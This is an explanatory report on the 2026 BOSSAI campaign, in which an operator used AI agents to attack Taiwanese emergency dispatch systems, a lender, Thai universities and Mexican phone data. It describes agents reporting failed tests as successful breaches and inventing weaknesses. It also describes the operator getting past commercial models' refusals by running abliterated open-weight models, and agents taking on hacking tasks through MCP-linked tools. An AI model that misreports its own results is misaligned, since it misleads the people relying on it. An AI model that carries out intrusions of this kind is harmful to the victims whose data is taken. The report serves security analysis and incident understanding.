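# The BOSSAI case and other 2026 hacking campaigns run by one person with AI agents

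## What did Acronis find, and how does it know?

According to the security company Acronis, one person in Taiwan used a set of 12 AI agents called BOSSAI to attack organisations around the world in 2026. Acronis' Threat Research Unit published the main source, *BOSSAI*, on 4 November 2026. The unit counts hundreds of targets in 11 countries, including government emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. It found no affiliation behind the campaign and presumes that the person running the agents wanted money. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents collected data from, or got into the systems of, about ten of the targets, all in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand.

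In *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, Reyes (2026) accounts for part of the gap between hundreds and ten. About 15 more organisations came under attack without a confirmed break-in, and in at least eight countries the agents had only scanned targets or lined them up for later. Those eight and the other three countries make up the headline figure of 11, so that figure mostly describes where the operator was looking.

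### How an AI agent works

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can explain how to book a meeting but cannot open a calendar. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can plan and carry out a task over many steps. An agent framework, which Acronis calls a "harness", is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop.

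Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find an hour next week when three colleagues can meet. The framework sends the model this request and a list of tools for reading calendars, booking rooms and sending invitations. The model writes a short plan, then a request in a fixed format for the three calendars. The framework detects the format, runs the calendar program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Everybody is free on Tuesday at ten, so the model requests a room for that hour, but none is available. It then requests one for Thursday at two, gets it, and requests that the invitations be sent. Its next message is just a note that the meeting is booked, with no tool request, so the framework stops the loop.

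The agent made four tool calls in response to the worker's one sentence, choosing each based on the previous result. The same loop can go wrong without anyone noticing. If the calendar program fails to log in and returns an empty page, the model may conclude that all three people are free all week, book a useless slot and report success. The BOSSAI files contain similar errors, which affect how far anyone can trust those files.

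An MCP server is a program that lets a model use an outside tool through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, so programmers don't have to write a new connection to the tool for each model. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that BOSSAI's operator had a set of MCP servers linking the models to network scanners, password guessers, automated browsers and other security software.

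Much of that software is made for penetration testing, in which authorised testers find and try out weaknesses in a system. A bank, for example, hires testers and gives them written permission. The tools also work without permission, and attackers have used them for as long as they have existed. Open-source platforms that come with agents already connected to such tools are newer, and Acronis says the operator used platforms of this kind.

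Who can stop an agent depends largely on where its model runs. People use a commercial model through its maker's service, so the maker can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, and the maker can't see what they do with them. Makers commonly train both kinds of model to decline harmful requests. Acronis says that commercial models helped BOSSAI's operator build infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness, and that Chinese open models also refused to help with hacking.

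That left abliterated models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The Hacker News reports that the attacking agents ran almost entirely on these, on systems the operator controlled, where the models' makers could not cut them off.

### The attacker's server

Acronis got its evidence from the attacker's own server. The researchers first took it for a badly configured development machine, but it turned out to be the working platform for the whole operation. According to The Hacker News, they found more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials such as passwords and keys, and victims' data.

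Investigators can learn different things from each kind of file. The conversations show what the operator asked for, what the model proposed and what it declined to do. The command history shows the commands that somebody typed. Credentials point to systems the operator might have been able to enter, though a password in a file may be outdated or wrong. Victims' data is the strongest evidence because it had to come from somewhere, but investigators still need to check its origin. For instance, the operator's directory of about 206,800 Mexican home phone records came from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecoms authority, according to Reyes. A large file of personal data on an attacker's machine is therefore not always proof of a break-in. "Collected data or accessed systems" is also a looser test than a confirmed breach, where the evidence shows that the attacker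 got into a system or took data from it.

A victim such as a university, by comparison, has its web server's log, which records the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page requested and the server's response. If an attacker uses SQL injection, which means slipping database commands into a web form, the unusual requests may well appear in that log. The address will often belong to a rented machine in a data centre. The log entries may not show whether the requests came from an agent or from a person running an ordinary script.

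A victim's log also contains nothing about other victims. BOSSAI's operator selected 489 potential targets at 45 Thai institutions, and the agents collected data from three universities. Staff at any one of the three could have worked out from their own records that someone had accessed their database, but not that the operator had also selected targets at 44 other institutions.

Some events leave no trace in a victim's logs, such as when a model refuses to write an attack, an agent drops a target, or the operator picks a bank as a target but never attacks it. In this case, evidence of such refusals and wasted effort has to come from the attacker's side, so the server is very important for judging what the agents contributed.

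Other investigators also found attackers' exposed servers in 2026. The DFIR Report (2026), a publication by incident responders, described one with more than 13,000 files from a mass credential-theft operation. The files showed that the operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, day to day to troubleshoot and refine the data-collection system. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found an open directory on a Chinese-speaking attacker's server. It held a list of about 170,000 web addresses, which no victim could have reconstructed from its own systems. The attacker had split the list into 17 files to make scanning faster.

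A third find shows the limits of this kind of evidence. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) is based on an open directory on an attacker's staging server. The hundreds of files there included the AI agent's own logs, but The Record reported that the researchers had not determined how the attackers first got into the ministry's network. An attacker's server holds only what the attacker kept there. According to Lagonsin, BOSSAI's operator also had a fleet of rented servers, his own graphics processors and further rented computing power. Even 90,000 files may therefore leave out part of his work.

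In all of these cases, researchers could read the files because the attackers had left a machine open. Attackers who run agents more carefully and lock the server don't end up in such reports, so the mistakes in the BOSSAI record may reflect careless operators more than attackers in general.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The detailed account rests entirely on Acronis's reading of one server. Acronis sells security products, so it has some interest in making attackers look formidable, and parts of its report do lean that way, with talk of the shape of things to come. But the report also describes at length agents that failed, refused, invented findings or overwhelmed the operator with output, and Acronis calls the failure rate of AI agents underreported. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably have left that out, which is a reason to take the account seriously.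 The files still need an independent review, and no outside group is known to have done one.

Outlets in English and Thai have repeated Acronis's research, which can give the false impression that several sources confirmed it. The Hacker News covered the findings on 9 November, and Reyes, drawing on The Hacker News, covered them the same day. SpringNews' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026) followed in Thailand on 12 November. It credits the country's national cyber agency, which sounds like a second source, but the findings are Acronis's, and SpringNews doesn't report that the agency checked them itself. Reyes opens with the word "Confirmed" but ends with a more accurate description, rating confidence in the analysis as moderate because it rests on a single secondary report.

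Acronis watched the operation for only 12 days, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (17 November 2026). Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says the attacks on the island's emergency services began in April 2026, about seven months before its searches on 12 and 13 November. If both are describing the same operation, Acronis watched roughly a twentieth of it. Some of the files presumably predate those 12 days, so the record may reach further back, but the success rate during them is not a safe estimate for the whole campaign.

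The files themselves can also be wrong. Agents wrote many of them, and some of BOSSAI's agents mistook failed tests for successful ones. Lagonsin reports that more than half of the high- and critical-severity findings from one penetration-testing tool were false positives, meaning that the reported weaknesses did not exist. An agent's report that it broke into a system is therefore only a claim, and Acronis had to work out which break-ins were real. It evidently did some of this checking, since it rejected a critical flaw that a scanner had reported at a national disaster-response centre.

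In its summary, Acronis reports confirmed theft of medical and personal data from emergency services and universities. But The Hacker News noticed that the detailed account of the Taipei patient-records platform shows only that anyone could access the records without a login, so the operator could have copied them but may not have. The account does describe the agents extracting the city's emergency dispatch records.

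*駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relays the Investigation Bureau's allegation that hackers ran an automated attack system named BOSSAI from rented servers abroad and used several AI agents against emergency dispatch systems. The name, method and type of target all match what Acronis found. The bureau made its case public after Acronis had published, so the name alone would prove little. But the bureau says it discovered the hackers separately, while investigating funeral businesses that had obtained ambulance data, which makes it unlikely that Acronis misread what the server was for. The bureau's case doesn't verify Acronis's count of hundreds of targets, the events in Thailand and Mexico, or the claim that there was a single operator. The bureau has three suspects, which fits poorly with that last claim.

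An earlier case in Taiwan illustrates what outside scrutiny can add. The Israeli security company Dream reported that an attacker using mainstream AI tools had needed about four days in July to map 21 linked government systems, break into 85 accounts and take more than 2,500 staff records. SC Media reported that Taiwan's government confirmed an attack, but that many security professionals stopped short of calling it "fully autonomous", as some of the press had.

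The obvious way to check the BOSSAI findings would be to compare the server's files with the victims' own logs and see whether the times and requests match, but the victims would need to know about the attacks. According to The Hacker News, Acronis does not say in its report whether it told the affected organisations or the Taiwanese authorities, or whether outsiders can still reach the exposed data. The fire department of Taoyuan, a city in northern Taiwan, told reporters that it had tightened the connections between its systems after receiving intelligence about the attacks, but did not say who had sent it. By contrast, Hunt.io and Diachenko say they notified Thailand's authorities on 15 July 2026, got an acknowledgement the same day and held publication for seven days.

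## How did the BOSSAI agents work, and what did the human do?

BOSSAI had 12 agents, but only nine were active while Acronis was watching. Radar Digital says their jobs included maintaining servers, finding weaknesses, developing tools and carrying out attacks. Lagonsin also lists report writing. Acronis notes that the agents' roles sometimes overlapped.

The number of agents, 12, is a poor measure of the operation's size. An operator can create another agent by writing new instructions for a model he already runs, so 12 agents could share two or three models. They also don't all have to work at the same time.

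### The parts of the system

Some of the agents built and maintained the platform, mostly with commercial models. Others used it to scan and attack, mostly with abliterated ones.

The agents used ordinary security software, which they reached through MCP servers. A network scanner lists the machines on a network and the services running on them. Other programs in BOSSAI's collection test web forms for SQL injection, guess passwords, or take software apart to show how it works. An automated browser opens web pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons as a person would.

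A human tester using such tools runs the scanner, reads a long list of results, picks a promising one, chooses the next tool and fills in its settings. In BOSSAI, a model did much of that work. The operator used ready-made open-source platforms, so he didn't have to design the whole system himself.

The operator could run altered models himself on graphics processors, which were originally made for drawing images but are also good at the arithmetic inside a language model. But he had only a few processors, and Acronis describes the local models as short of computing resources. His rented servers were virtual private servers, each a share of a machine in somebody else's data centre.

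### How a finding moved from one agent to another

Suppose one agent looks for weaknesses in an organisation's websites. Its framework runs a scanner and adds the results to the text that the model reads. The model finds a search form that seems to pass visitors' text straight to a database. It requests a test of the form, reads the result and writes a report of a probable SQL injection vulnerability, rated high severity. The agent then stops, and the report stays in its own conversation, where the attacking agent can't access it.

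The operator now has to read the report and decide whether to follow it up. If he does, he pastes the text into a conversation with the attacking agent. That agent's model starts from the pasted text, tries to exploit the weakness, reads the response and writes its own report. The operator must read that report before anything else can happen.

The example is invented, but it follows the procedure Acronis found. Lagonsin reports that the agents did not communicate directly and that the operator moved outputs between tools by hand, often pasting one agent's report into another.

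An agent could run one test after another within a task without a break, but between tasks the work moved only as fast as a person could read, choose and copy, with breaks for sleep. Acronis compares the speed of the attacks to that of campaigns described in threat reports by the AI company Anthropic. The comparison may well hold for single tasks, but it seems unlikely to hold for a chain of several agents with a human between each pair.

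When the operator copies a report by hand, the attacking agent may also get a conclusion without the evidence for it. The report is a summary, so it may include the finding that a form is vulnerable but omit the server's response or earlier tests that gave a different result. Unless the operator copies that material too, the agent has little way to tell if the finding is wrong.

However, the arrangement gave the operator a veto, because he had to act before one agent could exploit a weakness that another had found. He did not have the same control if a single agent did both jobs, which the overlapping roles may have allowed.

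### Is "mesh" the right word?

Each of BOSSAI's nine agents was connected only to the operator, an arrangement network engineers call a star. Acronis calls BOSSAI a mesh and describes the agents as working together, but in a mesh network the machines connect directly to one another.

A mesh can usually route messages around a member that drops out, but a star stops passing messages when its centre fails. If BOSSAI's operator took a day off, an agent could carry on with its current task, but its findings would wait until he came back.

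Lagonsin and The Hacker News both make clear that the agents did not brief each other or divide up the work. "Set of agents" is therefore more accurate than "mesh of 12 AI agents", which will probably make readers think they did. Acronis's word "mesh" does fit in a looser sense, because the agents, frameworks, MCP servers and security tools were mixed together in one working environment and served a common goal. Acronis's report also introduces the label "AI-augmented threat actor", which suits the case better because it treats the person as the attacker and the AI as his equipment.

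### False findings and misread tests

The clearest figure on the system's reliability covers only one penetration-testing tool, which was wrong in more than half of its high- and critical-severity findings. Security tools rate findings by how much damage an attacker could do with them, and people normally start with the most severe, so these errors were in the findings the operator would have looked at first.

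The false alarm about Taiwan's national disaster-response centre concerned a type of flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a web server, according to The Hacker News. If the flaw had been real, it would have been one of the most serious weaknesses on the operator's list of Taiwanese emergency services.

Ordinary scanners also produce false positives, so AI isn't necessarily the cause of every one. For example, a scanner may detect an old version number on a server and report every flaw known in that version, even though the owner has already fixed them. The published figure also covers only the more serious findings from one tool, so it isn't an error rate for BOSSAI as a whole.

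Other errors do come from the models. Acronis recorded agents inventing weaknesses, and it says weaker models are especially prone to this when they handle large amounts of data. A scan of one large network can produce thousands of lines, and a model that loses track of some of them may fill the gap with something plausible. The abliterated models, which were the weaker ones, were used to read these results.

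Agents also recorded failed tests as successes. This is an easy mistake to make because computers often report failure in confusing ways. For example, when a requested page doesn't exist, a website may show an error message but send the code that normally means the request succeeded. A person would read the message and move on, but a model that gives more weight to the code may record that it has found a hidden page.

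The two kinds of error make each other worse. For example, an attacking agent might test 100 serious findings, of which 55 are false, and misread one failed test in five as a success. The share of false findings is in line with what Acronis found, but the misreading rate is made up for this example. Every test of a false finding should fail, so the agent would report 11 break-ins that never happened. Even if it got in through all 45 real weaknesses, about a fifth of its 56 reported break-ins would be false. If the operator pasted those reports into a third agent, that agent would start work on systems that nobody had entered.

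Lagonsin mentions that the altered models sometimes made the opposite mistake and missed targets. These errors are much harder to count than false reports, because an overlooked weakness leaves no report for an investigator to check. The list of known failures is therefore probably incomplete.

The operator received the agents' reports and could have caught many of the false findings if there had been fewer reports to read. Acronis describes agents bombarding him with information, and Lagonsin reports more output than one person could manage efficiently. The agents wrote only some of the 90,000 files on the server, so that count doesn't show how much he had to read. For a rough sense of scale, the Thai part of the campaign had 489 potential targets. If agents had written one report on each, and the operator had spent five minutes per report, reading them all once would have taken him about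 41 hours, or a full working week.

According to Radar Digital, the incorrect reports hindered his work. He alone checked the agents' reports and passed them from one agent to another, so the time he spent on bad reports delayed the good ones.

### The Honduran host

The operator gave his agents a lot of freedom and told them not to bother him. Acronis considers the freedom excessive and blames it for a series of missed opportunities. In the best-known one, an agent working on a search related to Mexico came across a military system in Honduras, judged it out of scope and dropped it.

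In penetration testing, the scope is the list of systems that the client allows the testers to touch. BOSSAI's operator had no client and no permission. His agents may have picked up the habit of staying in scope from the penetration-testing platforms, which are designed for testers who have such a list. Or the model may just have followed its instructions closely, since the task concerned Mexico, not Honduras.

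In either case, the agent in the Mexican search treated the Honduran system as outside its task. This differs from a refusal, in which a model treats a request as something it shouldn't do. An abliterated model, which has been modified to remove refusals, can therefore still stick to its task.

The matter ended there because of the operator's order not to bother him. The agent could not stop and ask about what it had found, so it had to either go ahead or leave the system alone, and it chose to leave it alone. The operator could have answered its question in a few seconds. His order prevented short questions like this one but did not reduce the large number of long reports he received.

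Acronis calls the outcome ironic because the base was potentially a lucrative target, but that is a guess about its value. Lagonsin refers to a military "host", a single computer on a network, which could have been anything from a sensitive system to a public web page. The operator might still have wanted it, since Acronis lists military systems among his targets and thinks he was trying to compromise as many organisations as possible.

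The same order could have had a worse result. Acronis warns that agents working without restriction may stray from their assigned task, which it calls "scope drift". An agent that drifted during the Mexican search might have attacked the Honduran system without asking, and the operator would have learned afterwards that he had attacked a foreign military. That error is more dangerous for an organisation near a target, because it could be attacked without any human having chosen it.

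### Which decisions were whose

BOSSAI's agents had considerable autonomy within a task but almost none between tasks. This is why Acronis can describe the system as excessively autonomous even though its operator was copying and pasting all day. The main decisions were divided between the agents and the operator as follows.

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries and kinds of organisation to go after | The operator | The Hacker News reports that he aimed the agents at them |
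| Which model to use for which job | The operator, within the limits that refusals set | Acronis reports that he turned to local models after commercial ones refused |
| Which tool to run next within a task | Mostly the agents | This is what an agent's loop does, and Acronis reports that the operator told them not to bother him |
| Whether a test had succeeded | The agents first, sometimes wrongly | Radar Digital reports failed attempts classed as successes |
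| Whether a newly found system belonged to the task | An agent, in the Honduran case | Lagonsin reports that the agent dropped it |
| Which report to pass on, and to which agent | The operator | Lagonsin reports that he moved the outputs by hand |

It is harder to tell whether the operator or the agents chose the Thai universities. According to Lagonsin, the operator found hundreds of potential targets with infrastructure search tools, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet. He then prioritized those that seemed most likely to be vulnerable. According to The Hacker News, the agents selected the 489 candidates. Both accounts could be right if the operator asked for Thai universities with weak systems and an agent ran the searches, ranked the results and gave him a list that he accepted largely unchanged.

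If so, the operator chose the country, the type of victim and the criteria for a good target, while the agent chose the individual victims. A Thai university might then have been attacked because its systems matched a description and a program put it near the top of a list, without any person having a particular reason to choose it.

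## What did the BOSSAI agents break into, and what was taken?

BOSSAI's agents took data from Taipei's emergency dispatch system, a Taiwanese lending firm and three Thai universities. They also got into the database of a company that supplies dispatch technology to fire services, bringing the total to six confirmed breaches. The Hacker News counts about ten, apparently because it uses a looser definition that includes an open patient-records platform in Taipei and phone listings in Mexico.

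The table sorts the targets by the strongest evidence for each, using details from The Hacker News, Lagonsin and Reyes. A scan shows little more than which software a system runs. A reported weakness may not exist, and the attacker may never have used a confirmed one. Once inside a system he could have copied its data, but there is evidence that he did so only for the targets in the top rows.

| Strongest evidence | Target | What the agents found or got |
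|---|---|---|
| Data taken | Taipei's emergency dispatch system | Case records for seven districts |
| Data taken | Taiwanese lending firm | Data from an account table |
| Data taken | Three Thai universities | A 2,563-row administrator table at one, student information at others |
| Data collected, no intrusion reported | Mexican phone listings | About 206,800 records, plus roughly 124,000 from a directory site |
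| System entered | Dispatch-technology vendor | Access to 18 or more database tables |
| Weakness confirmed | Taipei patient-care platform | Medical data from 2018, open without a login |
| Weakness confirmed | Two more Thai universities | SQL injection, but no confirmed theft |
| Weakness confirmed | Emergency management information system | An encryption key in the site's public code |
| Weakness confirmed | Mobile payments service | Accepted cards with the wrong security code |
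| Weakness reported | National disaster-response centre | A critical flaw that did not exist |
| Scanned or tried | National fire agency's login portal | Guessed logins, no confirmed access |
| Scanned or tried | Fire-department systems in five cities | The names of the software they run |
| Scanned or queued | Targets in at least eight other countries | No attack yet when Acronis looked |

### Taipei's dispatch records

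People in Taiwan call 119 for a fire engine or an ambulance. In Taipei, the agents extracted case records from the 119 system through its API, an interface that lets other programs request data. According to The Hacker News, each record includes the time of the incident, the type of response, the status of the case and the location down to the street.

A record like this can identify someone without naming them. If it shows an ambulance going to a short residential street at 3:10 a.m. for a cardiac arrest, a neighbour would know which household it was, and a stranger who got there quickly enough would see the ambulance outside. Such records could therefore be worth money to a funeral business, the kind of buyer Taiwanese investigators allege.

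The Hacker News stresses that these are case records, not live ambulance tracking, so the operator couldn't watch vehicles move across a map. But the newest records could have been only minutes old if BOSSAI's agents requested the latest cases every few minutes. The Hacker News gives no figure for how often they made requests.

It's also unclear how hard the records were to get. The Hacker News's account of the theft doesn't mention a stolen password or a flaw in the system, so the API may have answered anyone who sent it a request. If so, the theft would be weak evidence of the agents' skill, though the harm to callers would be the same.

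### Were the patient records stolen?

The Taipei fire department's patient-care platform needed no login and held data from 2018, including heart readings (ECGs) and video from inside ambulances. According to Lagonsin, it also held patients' vital signs.

Acronis reports "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data" in its summary, meaning that somebody copied the data out, but its detailed account describes the platform's records only as exposed. The press has carried both versions. Lagonsin, for example, lists emergency patient care records among the confirmed thefts near the top of an article but later reports only that the platform exposed them.

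The two versions may be compatible. Acronis might count the dispatch records as medical data, since a response type can reveal that someone's heart had stopped. The summary would then be accurate, but most readers would misunderstand it.

Or the agents may have copied a few patient records just by opening them. When an agent opens a web page, the contents become part of its conversation, and BOSSAI's server kept those conversations. An agent that opened one patient's file to see what the platform held would probably have left a copy on the operator's machine. Acronis could fairly call that exfiltration, though it would involve far less data than the theft of a whole archive.

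A third possibility is that the summary overstates the finding. The detailed account is safer to rely on in any case, because it describes one platform and the evidence for it, while a summary has to cover many cases in a sentence. Going by that account, the records were open to anybody and an attacker's agents found them, but nobody has shown that he took them in bulk.

The fire department may be able to settle the matter if it kept logs of who downloaded what. It would first have to know about the problem, and Acronis doesn't state whether anyone told the victims or the authorities. The logs might also show earlier visitors, since anyone who found the platform could get in without a login.

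### Other emergency-service targets

The dispatch-technology vendor is the clearest case of a break-in without a confirmed theft. The agents logged into the administration panel of its database with the default username and password for the root account, which has full rights. They then tried and failed to install a web shell, a small program that would have let the operator run commands on the vendor's server. So the operator could probably read and alter the database, but he did not control the machine it ran on.

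The Hacker News reports how many tables the agents could reach but not what the tables contained. They might hold real emergency calls or invented ones for demonstrating the product to customers. Attackers can sometimes use access to a supplier to reach its customers, but there's no report that this happened here.

The agents found an encryption key in the code that the emergency management information system's site sends to every visitor's browser. With the key, they could read session cookies, the data a website uses to recognise logged-in users, and found an administrator's identity there. Knowing the administrator's identity is not the same as logging in as that person, and The Hacker News reports no confirmed compromise.

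The agents tried to guess logins for the national fire agency's single sign-on portal, which is one login page for several systems, but Acronis found no confirmed access.

張 reports that Taiwanese investigators, by contrast, allege that the hackers in their case broke into the systems of both the National Fire Agency and the Taoyuan fire department. A police account in 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) describes the data as the time, place and type of emergency calls. These details are similar to the fields in the Taipei records, but the police don't name Taipei as a victim. *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report from Taiwan's public broadcaster, describes the data as real-time dispatch information.

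Both accounts could be true, because "no confirmed access" at one portal doesn't rule out access elsewhere in an agency's network. The hackers could have got in outside the 12 days Acronis watched, or by another route. Taoyuan's fire department responded by tightening the connections between its systems, which would fit an entry through a link between two agencies better than one through a login page, though that is a guess.

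The police also had evidence that Acronis did not have. According to 報新聞, they compared records of abnormal connections to the systems with traces of the suspects' internet use. If those records hold up in court, at least two more names should be added to the list of BOSSAI's victims. The intrusions may not account for all the leaked ambulance data, because the police allege that the same funeral operator also bought radios set to the fire service's channels and listened to dispatch calls, which doesn't require AI.

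### The lender and the payment service

Outside the emergency services, the best-documented victim in Taiwan is the lending firm. Lagonsin reports that the agents confirmed 16 injection points there, separate places where a visitor's text can reach the database as a command. Because all 16 belonged to one company, they count as one breach.

The agents extracted account information from the firm. The published descriptions don't make clear whether this means borrowers' loan accounts, with names and debts attached, or just website logins. Exposure of the loan accounts would be much worse for customers.

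Lagonsin reports that one mobile payment service accepted bank cards even when the security code was wrong. Payment apps ask for this short code, which is printed on the card, when people add a card, because a thief who has only the card number shouldn't know it. Nobody has reported a theft through this weakness. BOSSAI's agents were prone to getting this kind of result wrong, since a service can appear to accept a card and then reject it a moment later. Acronis presumably checked, but Lagonsin doesn't describe how.

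### The Thai universities

SpringNews describes the 489 potential targets in Thailand as connection points or subsystems, so they are parts of the 45 institutions' networks. A single university could account for dozens of them, with separate entries for its library catalogue, its admissions site and so on.

SpringNews also says that the attacker scanned all 45, which may be an overstatement. The infrastructure search tools the operator used mostly return data their owners have already collected about machines on the internet, so a university could have been on the list before any BOSSAI agent contacted it.

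The agents confirmed SQL injection weaknesses at five universities and took data from three. For the other two, Lagonsin reports no confirmed theft, while SpringNews says the question is still open. The remaining 40 institutions can't assume they are safe, because the agents sometimes missed weaknesses and may not have tested every system on the list.

At one of the three, the agents took an administrator table with 2,563 rows. Each row in such a table usually stands for one account, and that is far more administrators than a university would be expected to have, so the table may well include lecturers, office staff or people who left years ago. If it also contained passwords, the theft would be more serious, because one working administrator password can open every student's file. SpringNews warns that leaked administrator passwords could give attackers a way into other systems, but doesn't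 report that this table held any.

The students' information came from the other breaches, and neither outlet gives the number of students. SpringNews says the main risks to them are impersonation and call-centre scams. For example, a caller who knows a student's name and faculty can pretend to be from the university's finance office.

By 12 November, Thailand's national cyber agency had posted about the case, and SpringNews had published safety advice from ThaiCERT, the country's computer emergency team. The advice is general guidance for all organisations. It doesn't show that anyone had contacted the three universities, or that the universities had told their students.

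### How much of the Mexican work was hacking?

The operator had two collections of Mexican data, and probably little of it, possibly none, came from break-ins. The larger is a directory of about 206,800 home phone records that he compiled from official data. Lagonsin reports that it covers several cities and affluent neighbourhoods and gives names, addresses and postal codes. The smaller, of roughly 124,000 records, came from scraping a directory site, which means using a program to copy its pages one after another. Directory sites exist to show people phone numbers, so the program may have copied only what any visitor could see.

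It is unclear where the names and phone numbers in the larger directory came from. Two of its known sources, government statistics and postal code lists, describe areas and don't normally name residents. The operator could have used them to pick out wealthy neighbourhoods and tidy up addresses, but he must have got the names and numbers elsewhere. They may have come from the third known source, the telecoms authority, or from a public phone directory, since Acronis includes phone directories among his targets. They could also have come from a stolen customer database, but none of the press accounts mentions a break-in at a Mexican phone company.

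Collecting public data can still do harm. A household is easier to pick out from a list of well-off homes with names, addresses and phone numbers than from millions of entries in a phone book. Collecting the data may also break privacy law, depending on how the operator got it and what he meant to do with it. But it isn't a breach like the Thai cases, because there is no report that he got past any protection.

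Together the two Mexican collections contain about 331,000 records, though some households may appear in both. That is far more than the 2,563 rows taken from the Thai university, but collecting them seems to have involved less intrusion than anything else in the campaign. The theft of the dispatch records probably did more damage per record, though The Hacker News doesn't say how many were taken.

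### From hundreds of targets to about ten

Acronis says the operator targeted hundreds of organisations. Whether that is right depends partly on how it counted Thailand. If each of the 489 Thai entries counts as a target, Thailand alone accounts for hundreds. If only the 45 institutions count, the total reaches 200 only if he targeted at least 155 other organisations. Some of those were in Taiwan, which he targeted more heavily than any other country.

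The agents attacked about 25 organisations. They got something from about ten of them, and there is no confirmed break-in at the other 15 or so. If the total really is in the hundreds, most of the rest were names on a list or had systems that an agent scanned.

Seven of the ten are easy to identify: the dispatch system, the patient platform, the vendor, the lender and the three universities. The Mexican directory site is probably an eighth. The rest may be other sources of the Mexican data, or the payment service.

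Acronis lists banks, military systems, e-commerce platforms and gambling sites among the targets, but Reyes lists no break-ins at any of them. The only military system that the press accounts describe is the Honduran host, which an agent found by accident and left alone.

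## Was the BOSSAI attacker one person?

Acronis's researchers are highly confident that one person in Hualien City, Taiwan, ran BOSSAI, according to The Hacker News. Taiwanese investigators allege that three hackers ran it. The number of attackers matters because BOSSAI is mainly interesting as an example of what one person can do with AI agents. The agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations, which is only three or four per person if three people shared the work equally.

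Lagonsin reports that the researchers found no clear political or ideological motive and thought the most likely aim was financial gain, although Acronis at one point calls the operation "persistent espionage campaigns", which might suggest government spies.

### What a server can show about its users

Investigators who get hold of a server can usually see which accounts logged in, when, and from which network addresses, but these records don't identify the person using an account. They can make three people who share a password look like one user, or one person with a laptop and a phone look like two. Even if a connection came from an address in Hualien, the user could have been in another city and routed his traffic through it.

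Writing style is more revealing. BOSSAI's server held the operator's conversations with his agents, and most people have habits in long conversations, such as favourite abbreviations, repeated typing errors or a particular way of scolding a model for its mistakes. If two people had taken turns, a careful reader would have a fair chance of noticing.

Working hours are a less useful clue here than usual, because one person has to sleep but agents can run commands all night. Investigators would have to separate what the operator typed from what the agents did, and look only at when the operator was typing.

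The way BOSSAI worked also suggests a single user. One person copied reports between the agents and received more than he could manage. Three operators could have split the reading, for example by country.

Still, it is much easier to prove that a second person existed than that one didn't. A single message asking a colleague for a password would show that the operator had help, but even 90,000 files can't rule out a partner who spoke to him only by phone.

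### How a funeral operator led police to the alleged hackers

The Taiwanese case began in September 2026, when a bereaved family argued heatedly with a funeral operator. 詹 reports that police came to deal with the quarrel, searched the operator and arrested him for carrying a vape cartridge containing etomidate, an anaesthetic banned as a drug in Taiwan. 報新聞 dates the arrest to 2 September and reports that police also accuse him of using the name of an unregistered funeral company, telling families that a public agency had sent him, charging high fees and not doing what he had promised.

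The police wanted to know how he found out about deaths. A prosecutor in Taoyuan directed a task force of local police and Investigation Bureau officers, including the bureau's cybersecurity staff. After more than two months, the task force had traced his information to two alleged sources: a 54-year-old dealer in second-hand radios, and a group of three men aged 35 to 38 with backgrounds in information technology.

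In November the task force arrested all four and seized computers, phones, tablets and notebooks. According to 張, officers searched eight places in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan, where the three alleged hackers and others connected with the case lived.

The Investigation Bureau announced the case on 16 November. It alleges that the three men had used BOSSAI since April to get dispatch information, including notices of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and had sold that information to funeral businesses. According to 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事* (2026), the alleged group called itself "bossjy". That looks more like one person's username than a group's name, but this is only a guess.

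Both accounts also point to Hualien, a county with less than 2% of Taiwan's population, so it would be quite a coincidence if Acronis and the task force were looking for different people. The task force could have read Acronis's report before the searches, so the match isn't fully independent, but investigators can't choose where a suspect lives. The published accounts don't make clear which of the people searched lives in Hualien, or whether that person is one of the three alleged hackers.

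### Why funeral businesses would pay

Most people whose hearts stop outside a hospital die, and their families then need a funeral director, often within hours and without having thought about it. The bureau says the stolen notices let funeral businesses reach the scene right after a death and approach the relatives first.

The trade in ambulance data is older than AI agents. Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), investigated a case in which a squad leader and ten other members of New Taipei's fire department leaked details of deaths and ambulance calls, and in some cases logins for the ambulance system, to three funeral businesses between September 2021 and July 2024. Prosecutors had already charged members of the group with corruption. Other funeral businesses hired hackers, and the Kaohsiung city government (高雄市政府) describes one man who admitted working for several of them.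 BOSSAI's operator would therefore not have had to create a market for ambulance data.

The funeral operator's role is less clear. 報新聞 describes him as working with the three men. According to 詹, he conspired with them from April, and the information then went on sale to the funeral trade, so he seems more like a partner or reseller than an ordinary customer. Neither outlet reports a price. The bureau mentions funeral businesses in general, but he is the only funeral operator among the publicly known suspects.

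If BOSSAI's operator meant to sell ambulance dispatch data to Taiwanese undertakers, that would explain why he spent so much effort on Taiwan's emergency services. It wouldn't explain why he also targeted Thai universities and Mexican phone records, which are no use to those buyers. Selling dispatch data may have been just one of several ways he hoped to make money.

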